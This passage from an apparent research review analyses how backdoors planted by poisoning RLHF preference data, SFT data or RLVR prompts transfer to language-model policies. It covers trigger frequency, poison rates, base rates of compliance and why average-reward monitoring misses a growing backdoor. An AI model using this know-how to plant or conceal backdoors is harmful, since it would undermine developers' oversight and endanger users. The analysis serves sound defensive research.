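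The reward model's errors on unfamiliar text could raise or lower the poisoned margin. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model on the policy's own responses and another only on responses from an existing dataset. On the policy's own text, the first model's reward variance was 0.63 and the second's was 0.31, so typical gaps between the second model's scores were about 29% smaller. Harmless-base, like that dataset, consists of other models' responses. If the poisoned margin shrank by the same proportion, from 2 to 1.41, the 89% endpoint in the earlier table would fall to 53%.

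The policy might learn to produce harmful responses that the poisoned reward model scores higher than anything in its training data, which would strengthen the backdoor. It might also learn to produce nonsense that scores highly, which would raise the reward without raising the attack success rate. Rando and Tramèr tried to prevent this by adding degenerate text to the reward model's training data as rejected responses. The KL penalty also helps by keeping the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Lowering $\beta$ raises the calculated endpoint, but it also weakens this penalty, so a margin measured on dataset pairs becomes a poorer guide to the rewards the policy receives.

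## How often training prompts contain the trigger

During PPO, the policy can learn to respond to the trigger only from prompts that contain it. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned 5% of harmless-base and ran PPO once through the same prompts, about 2,100 prompts ended in "SUDO" and about 40,400 did not. A poisoned reward model scores responses to those 40,400 much as a clean one would, so the policy learns nothing about the backdoor from them. The rarity of the trigger could explain why the backdoor transfers weakly from the reward model to the policy, but the usual experimental design makes this hard to check.

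### Two effects of the poison rate

Most experiments reuse the poisoned preference prompts for PPO, so raising the poison rate from 4% to 5% gives PPO 25% more triggered prompts and also tends to widen the reward model's margin. A threshold at 5% therefore has two possible explanations. The policy may need about 2,000 triggered prompts, and any reward model that reverses its preference on triggered prompts may be good enough. Or the policy may need a margin that the reward model reaches only at 5% poison, in which case a few hundred triggered prompts might be enough. Both explanations predict the same result at every poison rate as long as the margin and the number of triggered prompts rise together. Both factors may also contribute, since learning speed depends on their product. If the margin also grew by 25%, the push toward compliance would grow by 56%, and the poison rate alone couldn't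 show how much of the change in behavior came from each factor.

Replacing half of the PPO prompts with trusted ones would be a strong defense if the policy needs many triggered prompts, but it would do very little if the outcome depends on the margin. In that case, a developer would do better to check the preference labels.

Rando and Tramèr conclude from their two-epoch run at 3% poison that the poison rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts. The run suggests that the number alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the margin makes the difference. The second epoch repeated the clean prompts too, so the triggered share stayed at 3%. If updates on clean prompts partly undo what the policy learns from triggered ones, that share could matter as well as the number.

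A researcher could separate the two effects by keeping one poisoned reward model and varying how many PPO prompts contain the trigger. A limited search found no published experiment that does this. Sanderson and colleagues, like Rando and Tramèr, reuse the poisoned preference data for PPO, and *GREAT* doesn't state where its PPO prompts come from. Rando and Tramèr have released their poisoned reward models, so the experiment wouldn't require training new ones.

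### PPO prompts from another source

Mixing in other prompts makes the trigger rarer. In Bai and colleagues' mixture of preference prompts and generated ones, a trigger that an attacker had put in 5% of the preference prompts would have appeared in only about 1.4% of all the prompts. In a fully separate set, like the customer prompts used for InstructGPT, a string such as "SUDO" would almost never appear unless the attacker was also a customer and typed it in. The backdoor could then stay in the reward model indefinitely without reaching the policy.

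One of Sanderson and colleagues' control runs resembles this case. They first planted a backdoor through SFT by poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, which gave an attack success rate above 90%. They then ran PPO with a clean reward model and no triggered prompts. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero in all four models, which ranged from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A poisoned reward model would probably have had the same effect, because it scores responses to untriggered prompts much as a clean one does.

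Training on prompts without the trigger can weaken the backdoor. Rewarding refusals of ordinary harmful requests also taught the policies to refuse triggered ones, even though they initially complied with most of them. The KL penalty didn't preserve the backdoor, probably because the penalty applies only to training prompts, none of which contained the trigger.

Sanderson and colleagues also put one trigger in the SFT data for Llama-3 8B and a different one in the preference data. After PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect on the policy's answers. The PPO prompts included a trigger that reversed the reward, but it was the one from the preference data, so it did not reinforce the SFT backdoor.

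### A trigger that is already common

An attacker could avoid the problem by choosing a trigger that ordinary users already type. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used the word "How" at the start of a question. Their attacker leaves the prompts unchanged and only flips labels, aiming to make the model answer "How" questions at greater length. Longer answers cost more because providers usually charge by the token.

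The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instruction-following examples, then trained a reward model on the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 preference pairs. PPO ran for one epoch on prompts from the same dataset. The attacker flipped 5% of the preference pairs. If the researchers used the full dataset, that is about 16,500 pairs, nearly four times as many as in Rando and Tramèr's 10% condition.

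RankPoison, the researchers' method for choosing which pairs to flip, starts with "How" questions where the preferred answer is the shorter one. It keeps the pairs whose two answers get the most similar scores from a clean reward model, so that flipping them does little damage to safety training, and then picks those with the largest difference in length. For comparison, the researchers also flipped pairs chosen at random from the same starting set.

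| Labels flipped (5% of preference pairs) | Questions | Reward model favors the longer answer | Average length of policy's answers (tokens) | Policy's answer longer than the clean policy's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "How" | 32.9% | 65.3 | – |
| None | Other | 43.6% | 62.3 | – |
| Random choice | "How" | 58.6% | 67.1 | 45.90% |
| Random choice | Other | 44.0% | 61.3 | 37.62% |
| RankPoison | "How" | 64.8% | 80.8 | 70.15% |
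| RankPoison | Other | 44.3% | 71.1 | 54.37% |

The RankPoison backdoor transferred to the policy, which gave a longer answer than the clean policy to 70.15% of "How" questions and 54.37% of other questions. But the backdoor from random flips barely transferred, even though those flips also reversed the reward model's usual preference for shorter answers to "How" questions.

Both attacks in this comparison used the same trigger word, poison rate and PPO prompts, so the trigger was equally frequent in both. They differed only in which pairs the attacker flipped. A common trigger is therefore not enough for transfer, and what the reward model learns must matter too. RankPoison flipped pairs with larger differences in length, which may have taught the reward model a wider margin in favor of long answers, although Wang and colleagues don't report margins. As in Rando and Tramèr's work, a small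 change in the reward model's accuracy came with a large change in the policy.

They also ran the attack with no trigger, flipping labels on all kinds of questions. PPO could then train the policy to write longer answers on every prompt, but the attack still failed with 1% of the pairs flipped and needed at least 3%. So a threshold in the poison rate can appear even without a rare trigger.

The success with "How" doesn't show that a common trigger would also work for harmful answers. When a policy samples several answers to one question, some will nearly always be longer than others, so PPO can start rewarding the longer ones immediately. A policy trained to refuse may almost never produce a harmful answer for PPO to reward. RankPoison may have transferred because "How" is common, because long answers are common, or both. Testing the same length attack with a rare trigger such as "SUDO" would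 help separate these explanations.

Wang and colleagues also tested a less ordinary behavior by flipping 5% of the labels, with no trigger, to favor answers with more exclamation marks. The frequency of exclamation marks in the policy's answers was 76.31%, compared with 1.70% for a policy trained on clean data. This suggests that PPO can greatly amplify an unusual habit when the habit raises the reward on every prompt. But the 1.70% was measured after PPO, and the starting model may have used exclamation marks more often.

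A trigger this common also makes it harder to confine the behavior to triggered prompts. RankPoison lengthened answers to "How" questions by 15.6 tokens on average and answers to other questions by 8.8 tokens. The reward model's preferences on the other questions had hardly changed, so PPO probably spread the longer answers from triggered prompts to clean ones. In Sanderson and colleagues' control run, refusals spread in the opposite direction.

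### Poisoning a single topic

Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning only prompts about murder, choosing the most harmful conversations on that topic. This worked at a poisoning rate of 3%, whereas random poisoning needed about 5%. The backdoor worked on prompts about murder but generalized little to other harmful topics.

The total number of triggered prompts can't explain this, because random poisoning at 3% puts just as many into PPO. The attacks differ in how densely those prompts cover the topic. Rando and Tramèr list reward-model results for the single-topic attack up to a 5% poison rate but not at 10%, probably because the topic, murder, has too few prompts. If so, murder prompts make up between 5% and 10% of the data, and the 3% attack put a trigger on between 30% and 60% of them, compared with about 3% under random poisoning. PPO would then have fewer clean murder prompts for training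 the policy to refuse, and the triggered ones would reinforce each other.

The single-topic attack also poisoned the reward model more strongly. The reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs was 30.2%, compared with 38.2% for random poisoning at the same rate. That could have helped the attack, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because random poisoning at 4% gave almost the same accuracy (30.4%) and put more triggered prompts into PPO, yet didn't produce a clear backdoor in the policy.

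Rando and Tramèr appear to have measured the 30.2% accuracy on their full test set, which covers many kinds of harmful request. If so, the reward model had learned to reverse its preferences on topics well beyond murder, but the policy's backdoor hadn't generalized that far. On those other topics the trigger never appeared during PPO, as would happen if a developer used separate prompts. This is probably the closest existing evidence that a backdoor can stay in the reward model without reaching the policy when PPO prompts don't trigger it. It isn't a clean test, because a reward model's accuracy on dataset pairs may not hold on the policy's own answers.

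An attacker with a fixed number of poisoned pairs seems to face a tradeoff between a strong backdoor on one topic and a weak one on all topics. A developer who tests only a broad sample of harmful requests could miss the single-topic backdoor.

*GREAT* supports this idea less than its success rates of 62–70% with "SUDO" suggest, because it put triggers only on violent prompts. It found 8,578 of these in harmless-base, so a poison rate of 1% covers about 5% of them and a rate of 10% covers about half.

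*GREAT* reports harmful answers to 23–25% of normal inputs, but this is not a fair baseline for those success rates. Only 50 of the 200 test prompts behind it were violent requests without a trigger. The other 150 were helpfulness prompts, 50 of them with a trigger. The gap of about 40 percentage points therefore compares different kinds of request and overstates the effect of the trigger.

When an unfamiliar angry sentence replaced "SUDO" in violent prompts, the same policies gave harmful answers to 42–44% of them at 1% poison and 46–49% at 10%. Against this better baseline, "SUDO" added only 19 to 24 points, although the angry sentences may also have changed the answers. The effect hardly grew when triggered prompts became ten times as common. The policies had gone through three epochs of SFT, apparently on the poisoned data, so some of the effect may have existed before PPO began.

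### Reinforcement learning without a reward model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no learned reward model. Instead, a program checks whether the answer to a math, science or coding problem is correct. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) attacked this kind of training by adding poisoned prompts to the training set. On those prompts, a response that complies with a harmful request can earn a reward, while a refusal earns none.

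Each training set combined 200 poisoned prompts with 8,000 math problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 coding problems, so 1.5% to 2.4% of the prompts were poisoned. Training used GRPO for five epochs with eight rollouts per prompt, so the policy produced about 8,000 triggered rollouts. The five models tested were Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B.

| Training prompts | Attack success rate with the trigger, across models and tasks |
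|---|---|
| No further training | 9.0–24.6% |
| Clean prompts only | 10.7–25.8% |
| Poisoned prompts only | 58.9–76.9% |
| Clean and poisoned prompts together | 60.5–76.3% |

Reinforcement learning can pick up a trigger that appears in only about 2% of prompts. Diluting the poisoned prompts with 40 to 65 times as many clean ones made almost no difference. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues varied the amount of clean data and found similar results as long as the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern, mainly for pretraining, where a model learns directly from poisoned text.

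The success rates look more dramatic than they are because Guo and colleagues sampled eight responses to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. A policy that complied with every request 11% of the time would score about 60% on this measure. The average harmfulness score for the 7B Qwen model still rose a lot, from 0.05 to 0.35.

The result may not carry over to PPO on harmlessness data. In RLVR, the clean prompts are math, science and coding problems, so training on them doesn't reward refusals. In RLHF, most of the clean prompts may be harmful requests for which refusing gets a higher reward. Clean updates would then work against the backdoor, so the share of triggered prompts could matter much more. The attacker in RLVR also gets a clear reward signal without first corrupting a reward model, and GRPO's normalization strengthens that signal when successful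 responses are rare.

Guo and colleagues compared their attack with a version of Rando and Tramèr's, with 5% of the harmlessness data poisoned. The latter was the weakest of the methods they tried. They attribute this to an insufficient training signal but don't make clear how many triggered prompts PPO received, so the comparison can't show whether trigger frequency was responsible.

Their trigger is also a long set of instructions rather than a short word like "SUDO", and it already makes some models more likely to comply before any training. The researchers selected poisoned prompts on which other models had sometimes given responses that were both harmful and correct. When they skipped that check, the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 harmful requests, fell from 59.0% to 9.3%. The trigger presumably appeared just as often in training, but on prompts where the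 policy produced far fewer harmful responses to reinforce.

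## Whether the policy ever produces the response the poison rewards

A poisoned reward model can reinforce harmful answers only if the policy generates some. This is an exploration problem, because a reinforcement learning algorithm receives a reward for an action only when the policy samples it.

A low base rate slows learning even when training follows the exact average gradient, as the two-outcome calculation showed. Real PPO runs estimate that gradient from a limited number of rollouts, so learning also depends on which responses happen to be sampled.

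### Counting the rewarded rollouts

The table shows how many compliant responses to triggered prompts the reward model would score during one pass of PPO through the 42,537 training prompts in harmless-base. It assumes that the policy generates one response per prompt and keeps behaving as it did at the start.

| Base rate | Compliant rollouts at 5% poison | Chance of none | Compliant rollouts at 0.5% poison | Chance of none |
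|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 | almost zero | 2.1 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 2.1 | 12% | 0.21 | 81% |
| 0.01% | 0.21 | 81% | 0.02 | 98% |

At a base rate of 1%, an attacker who poisons 5% of the pairs can expect about 21 rewarded rollouts per epoch. If the attacker poisons only 0.5%, the expected number falls to about 2, with a 12% chance of getting none. Lowering the base rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the expected number of rewarded rollouts as much as removing nine-tenths of the poison does.

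In the two-outcome calculation, when the policy complies 1% of the time, about 99% of the average push toward compliance comes from those few compliant rollouts. The rest comes from refusals, which score slightly below average. If early updates raise compliance, later triggered prompts will produce more compliant rollouts than the table predicts. But updates on clean prompts, which reward refusing, could lower compliance before the policy produces its first compliant rollout.

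The same poisoned reward model can be dangerous for one policy and harmless for another. In their work on reward variance, Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a reward model can work well for training one language model but poorly for training another. A developer who sees no transfer of the poison to one policy can't assume that the reward model is safe for another.

Ordinary tuning is unlikely to make the policy produce the response the poison rewards. In their earlier work on vanishing gradients, Razin and colleagues ran PPO on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. For many prompts, the starting model's answers all earned similarly low rewards, and the average training reward reached only 0.10. None of the changes they tried to PPO, which were a higher learning rate, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output, improved it. A round of SFT before PPO raised it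 to 0.54.

Even after SFT with only 1% of the labeled examples and 40% of the usual training steps, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. Razin and colleagues studied training without poisoning, but they expected the most difficulty when developers try to reverse a model's existing behavior, as an attacker would when trying to make a safe model comply with harmful requests. A small amount of poisoned SFT data might help the attacker in the same way.

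Their theory suggests why. For simple linear models, they prove that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least in proportion to the inverse of the reward variance, while the time SFT needs grows at most with the logarithm of that inverse. In the two-outcome case, lowering the base rate of the rewarded outcome from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the reinforcement learning bound by about 100 and roughly doubles the SFT bound.

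The attack that Guo and colleagues ran without a reward model is consistent with this. Their trigger raised the compliance of Qwen2.5-7B on JailbreakBench from 2% to 18% before any training, so reinforcement learning had some compliant responses to reward from the start. They also favored poisoned prompts on which other models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and dropping that preference cut the final attack success rate from 59.0% to 42.6%. SFT, which doesn't need the model to produce the response on its own, had about as much effect with 50 poisoned examples as their method had with 200.

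### Starting rates and success under Best-of-N

The most detailed figures on starting rates come from *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which tested an attack with no trigger. The attack was meant to make a model mention a chosen name in a chosen tone, for instance to praise Coca-Cola in answers on any subject. The paper reports 24 attacks, one for each combination of six names (three companies, Antifa, Planned Parenthood and refugees), two tones and two datasets.

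The two datasets were helpful-base, with about 44,000 preference pairs, and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), with 349,000 pairs based on Reddit votes. Baumgärtner and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to rewrite preferred replies to include the target. They added 2,000 poisoned pairs to helpful-base (4.6% of its original size) and 3,500 to SHP (1.0%). At least half of these pairs ranked a reply containing the target above an ordinary rejected reply. The others trained the reward model to give lower scores to replies that mentioned the same name in the wrong tone. Target replies also went into the SFT data, at 2.3% for helpful-base and 5.1% for SHP.

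The researchers used Google's FLAN-T5 models, with 3 billion parameters for the reward model and 11 billion for the policy. They trained the policy with Best-of-N instead of PPO. The policy generated 32 responses to each training prompt, and the reward model scored them. The researchers then used SFT to train the policy on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. They did this three times.

An attack counted as successful if the target became more common over the rounds and ended up in at least 10% of the answers to test prompts. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded, including 11 of the 12 that aimed for praise and 7 of the 12 that aimed for criticism. Ten of the praise attacks ended with the target in at least 93% of answers.

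Every attack succeeded if the target appeared in more than 5.3% of answers after SFT. That was the highest starting rate among the attacks that failed, but it isn't a minimum for success, because 6 of the 12 attacks that started at or below it succeeded.

The second threshold concerns the reward model. Baumgärtner and colleagues measured how often it preferred a reply containing the target to the original preferred reply. They report 82.8% as a lower bound for success, with one exception. Four attacks fell below it and three of those failed. These five attacks show how loosely both thresholds fit:

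| Dataset | Target | Reward model prefers target reply | Target in answers after SFT | Target in answers after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpful-base | Praise of refugees | 95.4% | 3.1% | 99.7% |
| SHP | Praise of Coca-Cola | 94.0% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| helpful-base | Criticism of Shell | 86.7% | 1.5% | 52.2% |
| SHP | Criticism of Shell | 91.6% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| helpful-base | Criticism of Coca-Cola | 71.4% | 0.8% | 11.2% |

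The first two attacks had almost the same starting rate and the same reward-model accuracy, yet one succeeded on nearly every answer and the other failed. So these two numbers together don't determine the result. One possible reason is that accuracy was measured on PaLM 2's rewritten replies, whereas training depended on how the reward model ranked the policy's own responses.

Both thresholds are also correlational, because the researchers didn't hold the reward model fixed while varying the starting rate. On helpful-base, praise attacks had higher starting rates than criticism attacks and reward models that were more strongly poisoned, so it's impossible to tell from these data how much each contributed.

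The 5.3% figure may also overstate the base rate an attacker needs. The paper describes it as the share of the SFT model's samples that contain the target, but elsewhere describes the same set of figures as shares of top-ranked responses. If the second description is right, picking the best of 32 responses would already have made the target more common. If the reward model always ranked a response with the target first when there was one, a top-ranked share of 5.3% would correspond to a raw rate of only about 0.17%.

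These numbers don't apply to PPO, because Best-of-N makes exploration much easier. If the policy produces the target 1% of the time, at least one of 32 samples contains it for 28% of prompts. A fully poisoned reward model could then fill 28% of the next training set with the target after one round, and SFT trains on those responses directly. The size of the reward margin doesn't matter, since only the ranking decides which response is selected and the procedure has no KL penalty. Because this attack had no trigger, every prompt gave the policy a chance to produce the target. On helpful-base, a target with a 1% rate would appear in about 14,000 of the 1.4 million samples per round, compared with 21 in the PPO example above.

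Baumgärtner and colleagues expect PPO to be vulnerable as well, because the reward rose throughout their training, but they didn't test it.

The researchers did look at what might happen if only the SFT data were poisoned. They had a clean reward model choose among responses from the fully poisoned policies. After SFT, and again after the first round, it picked few responses that contained the target, even though some were available. It chose them often only once most of the responses contained the target. The researchers didn't train on these choices, so this is only an approximation, but it suggests that a clean reward model would have removed the behavior early on.

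### Poisoning the starting model as well

Sanderson and colleagues tested the two kinds of poison separately and together, this time with PPO. They trained Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B and 8B). The SFT set combined the 4,500 refusals of harmful requests with 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. To poison it, they added the trigger sentence to some of the harmful requests and replaced the refusals to those requests with harmful answers. To poison the reward model, they flipped preference pairs in harmless-base, as Rando and Tramèr had done.

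The researchers ran PPO for one epoch with a β of 0.3. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They then tested the policies on 250 held-out harmful requests, counting nonsensical answers as failed attacks.

| SFT poison (share of refusal examples) | Reward-model poison (share of harmless-base pairs) | Attack success rate after PPO |
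|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | Near zero in all four models |
| 0% | 5% | Near zero |
| 2% | 5% | High in the larger models, but not in Qwen3 1.7B |

Poisoning only the SFT data or only the preference data did not work, but poisoning both did. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because testing either poisoned dataset by itself would suggest that the pipeline was safe. In Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the SFT data, or about 23 examples, was enough to make triggered answers clearly more harmful than untriggered ones when 5% of the preference pairs were also poisoned. Adding more SFT poison made the triggered answers even more harmful.

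The evidence for the middle row is less complete than for the others. The paper's grid of success rates is labeled Qwen3 1.7B, but the label is probably a mistake, because the paper reports both that the combined attack largely succeeds in that grid and that Qwen3 1.7B resists it entirely. A separate grid for Llama-3 8B, scored by a clean reward model, shows the same pattern, with triggered and untriggered answers differing only when both datasets contain poison.

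### What the SFT poison contributed

The exploration problem offers a simple explanation. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples raised compliance with triggered requests above 90% before PPO started. If compliance was about as high on harmless-base and the policy's behavior stayed the same, the 2,127 triggered prompts would have produced roughly 1,900 compliant rollouts. With clean SFT data and a base rate of 0.1%, they would have produced about 2, leaving the poisoned reward model with almost no harmful answers to reward.

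The two-trigger run, which used different triggers in the SFT and preference data, supports this explanation. Both triggers had almost no effect on the final policy. SFT had presumably taught the model to comply only when it saw the SFT trigger, so at the start of PPO it almost never complied when it saw the preference trigger. If the SFT poison had weakened the model's refusals in general, the preference trigger should have had more effect. However, the weak result could also be due to the poison rates (1% for SFT and 3% for the reward model), which were lower than in the main experiment.

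Sanderson and colleagues also added a DPO stage between SFT and PPO, and poisoned 5% of the reward model's pairs in every run. When the DPO data was clean, DPO largely suppressed the SFT backdoor, and PPO with the poisoned reward model didn't bring it back. When the DPO data was poisoned, the backdoor lasted through PPO, whether or not the SFT data was also poisoned. Results were similar for Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The base-rate explanation predicts this pattern, because the outcome should depend on how often the policy complies when PPO begins, not on whether it complied earlier.

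The three-stage result also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor without eliminating it, because the attack success rate is high when the reward model is poisoned. But the clean and poisoned PPO runs started separately from the same kind of SFT model. Nothing had deactivated the backdoor before the poisoned run, so its survival there doesn't show that a deactivated backdoor was reactivated. The run with clean DPO in the middle tests reactivation more directly, and there the backdoor largely failed to return.

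Still, the researchers didn't measure the base rate well enough to show whether the policy ever produces a rewarded response. They tested the SFT models on requests similar to the SFT data, whereas PPO used prompts from harmless-base, many of which are longer conversations. They don't report how many rollouts complied during PPO. A test of 250 requests is also too small to distinguish between very low rates. Even if a model refuses all 250, its true compliance rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, so 2,127 triggered prompts could yield anywhere from zero to about 25 rewarded rollouts.

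At least three other explanations fit the results. One is that the SFT poison changed both the starting compliance rate and the rate that training would eventually reach. The KL penalty pulls the policy toward the SFT model, so if that model complies with 90% of triggered requests, the penalty favors the backdoor. With a β of 0.3 and a margin of 0.5, the earlier formula gives a final compliance rate of 98% from a base rate of 90%, but only 0.5% from a base rate of 0.1%. In that case, the near-zero result for reward-model poison alone could be the endpoint of training, and more exploration wouldn't change it. With a margin of 2, the same 0.1% base rate leads to 44%, so a near-zero result would suggest that training was unfinished. The paper doesn't report the margins needed to tell which case applies. The three-stage runs can't separate the two effects either. Their penalty pulled the policy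 toward the DPO model, so clean DPO changed both the starting rate and the endpoint.

SFT may also have taught the model to treat the trigger sentence as important. If the policy already separates triggered from ordinary prompts, updates that reward refusing on clean prompts would affect it less. The SFT poison would then help even if it raised compliance only slightly. The two-trigger result fits this explanation just as well, since the model had learned to treat the wrong sentence as important.

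The third possibility is that poisoned SFT data made it easier for the reward model to learn the trigger, producing wider margins at the same preference poison rate. This could have happened if Sanderson and colleagues built their reward model on top of the SFT models, as Rando and Tramèr did.

In the combined attack, the policy may have had little left to learn from the poisoned reward model, because it already gave harmful answers more than 90% of the time before PPO. PPO only had to avoid training them away. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a poisoned reward can preserve a backdoor, but weaker evidence that it can build one from a base rate of a few percent, as an attacker who controls only preference data would need it to. The runs with 0.5% SFT poison might come closer to that case, depending on how often those models complied before PPO.

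How long an SFT backdoor lasts depends on what the later training rewards. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports an SFT backdoor in an agent that handles customer-service tasks with software tools. The researchers trained the poisoned agent for one epoch of GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Task success rose from 35.4% to 44.6%, but the attack success rate stayed at 99.7%. The agent could finish a task and still carry out the attack, so the reward did not discourage the attack. In Sanderson and colleagues' clean PPO runs, by contrast, the reward favored refusing. The agent also trained on far fewer prompts than those runs used, which may explain some of the difference. A poisoned SFT model could thus keep its high base rate through a stage of task training, and a poisoned reward model could then reinforce the backdoor during RLHF.

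### Refusal training and the older 5% threshold

Rando and Tramèr found a working backdoor at 5% poison, but they poisoned the SFT data as well as the reward model. At that rate, about 2,100 of the roughly 86,000 SFT examples (around 2.5%) paired "SUDO" with the response that workers had judged more harmful. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect from reward-model poison at the same rate on the same dataset. In the newer study's terms, Rando and Tramèr's was a combined attack, so their 5% threshold doesn't show what reward-model poison can do alone.

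It is hard to say how much the SFT poison helped in the older study. Without PPO, it didn't produce a general backdoor, even though it used over 20 times as many poisoned examples as the 90 that gave Sanderson and colleagues a success rate above 90%. The newer study replaced firm refusals with openly harmful answers, which is a much clearer training signal than swapping two similar replies from harmless-base. But even a rise in compliance from 0.1% to 1% would give PPO ten times as many compliant rollouts to reinforce, and that rise would be hard to notice in an average score over 224 greedy answers.

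Rando and Tramèr's remark that the attack also works with clean SFT data need not conflict with the newer result, because clean SFT meant different things in the two studies. In the older study, it would mean imitating the preferred replies in harmless-base and helpful-base. The preferred reply in harmless-base is only the less harmful of two, and many of these replies engage with the request. Clean PPO then made the answers much safer, so the SFT models probably gave a fair number of harmful answers that a poisoned reward could reinforce.

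Sanderson and colleagues instead trained their models on thousands of explicit refusals before PPO. Even their poisoned SFT models complied with almost no harmful requests when the trigger was absent. For models trained on clean SFT data, the trigger is an ordinary sentence at the end of a request, so they probably complied with almost no triggered requests either. The refusal training may therefore have blocked the attack before PPO began. If so, the near-zero result for reward-model poison is better evidence for the value of a clean SFT stage than for PPO's resistance to poison. The same poisoned reward model might succeed against a starting model that refuses less consistently.

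The KL penalty strengthens the effect of refusal training by pulling the policy back toward a model that almost always refuses. If a developer trained refusals first and then used a weak penalty, the policy would still rarely sample the response the poison rewards, but after the first few rewarded rollouts, much less would pull it back toward refusing.

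## Number of rollout steps and unfinished training

The length of a PPO run affects whether the policy ever samples those first rewarded rollouts and whether training then builds on them. Researchers describe this length in epochs, steps or rollouts, and developers often judge progress by the average reward, but none of these measures shows whether behavior on triggered prompts has stopped changing.

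### Average reward and triggered prompts

When triggers are rare, even a large change on triggered prompts barely moves the average reward. If 5% of the PPO prompts contain the trigger, the poisoned margin is 2 points, and compliance with triggered prompts climbs from 1% to 50%, the average rises by 0.049. Individual scores vary far more than that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a standard deviation of 2.16 for the reward model used in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. With a standard deviation of 2, a developer would have to compare two stretches of training, each about 13,000 rollouts long, for a rise of 0.049 to exceed two standard errors. One pass through harmless-base, with one response per prompt, produces only 42,537 rollouts.

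Clean prompts also settle much sooner. In the two-outcome calculation without a KL penalty, suppose both kinds of prompt have the same margin, and the policy starts by refusing 70% of clean prompts and complying with 1% of triggered ones. Refusals on clean prompts reach 95% in about a hundredth of the time triggered prompts need to reach 50% compliance. The reward curve would look nearly flat for most of the run while the backdoor was still growing. The exact ratio assumes that training on one kind of prompt doesn't affect the other.

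Standard monitoring wouldn't help much. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source PPO implementation, lists mean score and mean KL divergence among the logged metrics, with no breakdown by type of prompt. The software also logs some sample answers, but if only 5% of the sampled prompts contain the trigger, few of those answers could show the backdoor. Unlike a developer who doesn't know the trigger, a researcher running a poisoning experiment can plot the results for triggered prompts separately.

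### A second epoch at 3% poison

Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for one epoch in their main experiments, and the attack failed at a 3% poisoning rate. When they trained a 7B policy for two epochs at the same rate, the attack succeeded, but the backdoor was weaker than after one epoch at 5%.

This is the most direct evidence that unfinished training explains some of the apparent robustness. The refusals after one epoch at a 3% poison rate were not the end result of training, so the 5% threshold partly reflects stopping after one epoch. Rando and Tramèr don't report a third epoch, or a second one at a lower poison rate, so nobody knows how far the threshold would fall with more training.

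Rando and Tramèr conclude instead that the poison rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts. The numbers behind that comparison are:

| | 3% poison, two epochs | 5% poison, one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct triggered prompts | 1,276 | 2,127 |
| Triggered prompts, counting repeats | 2,552 | 2,127 |
| Clean prompts, counting repeats | 82,522 | 40,410 |
| Reward model's accuracy with trigger | 38.2% | 28.2% |
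| Backdoor in the policy | Present but weaker | Present |

The two-epoch policy was trained on 20% more triggered prompts, so the number of these prompts can't be the whole explanation. But changing the poison rate also changed several other things.

The most important factor is probably the reward model, which reversed its judgments more thoroughly at 5%. If progress depends on the number of triggered prompts multiplied by the margin, the two-epoch run would make less progress if its margin was more than 17% smaller. Accuracies can't be converted into margins, but a gap that large would be unsurprising given the 10-percentage-point difference in accuracy.

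The two-epoch run also repeated 1,276 triggered prompts instead of using 2,127 different ones, and it included twice as many clean prompts on which the reward model scored refusals higher. The starting policy in the 3% run was also trained on 40% fewer poisoned examples during SFT. Any of these differences could have weakened the backdoor, even if the share of triggered prompts in PPO had no effect.

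The inference reasonably describes what an attacker gains from a higher poison rate. It is less useful to a developer, who chooses the number of epochs but can't see the poison rate. At a fixed poison rate of 3%, only the longer run produced a backdoor.

### Checkpoints during PPO

Sanderson and colleagues tested their policies at 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500 steps. In the two-stage runs, SFT had already introduced the backdoor, so the checkpoints show whether it persists, not how a backdoor develops from a low base rate.

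With a clean reward model, triggered answers matched the clean baseline's scores at all three checkpoints, so most of the backdoor had apparently disappeared by step 2,500. When 5% of the reward model's training pairs were poisoned, the larger models' triggered answers stayed clearly more harmful than the baseline. Sanderson and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, and they don't discuss whether the policies were still changing at step 7,500.

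Even a flat curve at that point would be weak evidence of convergence, because the learning rate fell linearly during PPO. If it reached zero at step 7,500, the last third of the steps accounted for only 11% of the learning rate summed over all steps. The policy could stop changing simply because the updates had become tiny.

It is also unclear what they mean by a step. They report one epoch with an effective batch size of 16, which would be about 2,660 updates on harmless-base if each batch produced one update, but they have a checkpoint at 7,500 steps. One possible reason is that PPO often reuses each batch of rollouts. Hugging Face's implementation makes four passes over each batch by default, which would give about 10,600 updates per epoch and put step 7,500 about 70% of the way through. The policy would then have seen about 1,500 triggered prompts at 5% poison. If each step instead used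 16 new prompts, it would have seen about 6,000, but the run would have lasted almost three epochs. Each step could also be a smaller batch, with gradients combined across several batches before each update. The step count alone therefore leaves the amount of triggered training uncertain by a factor of four.

### When more training may not help

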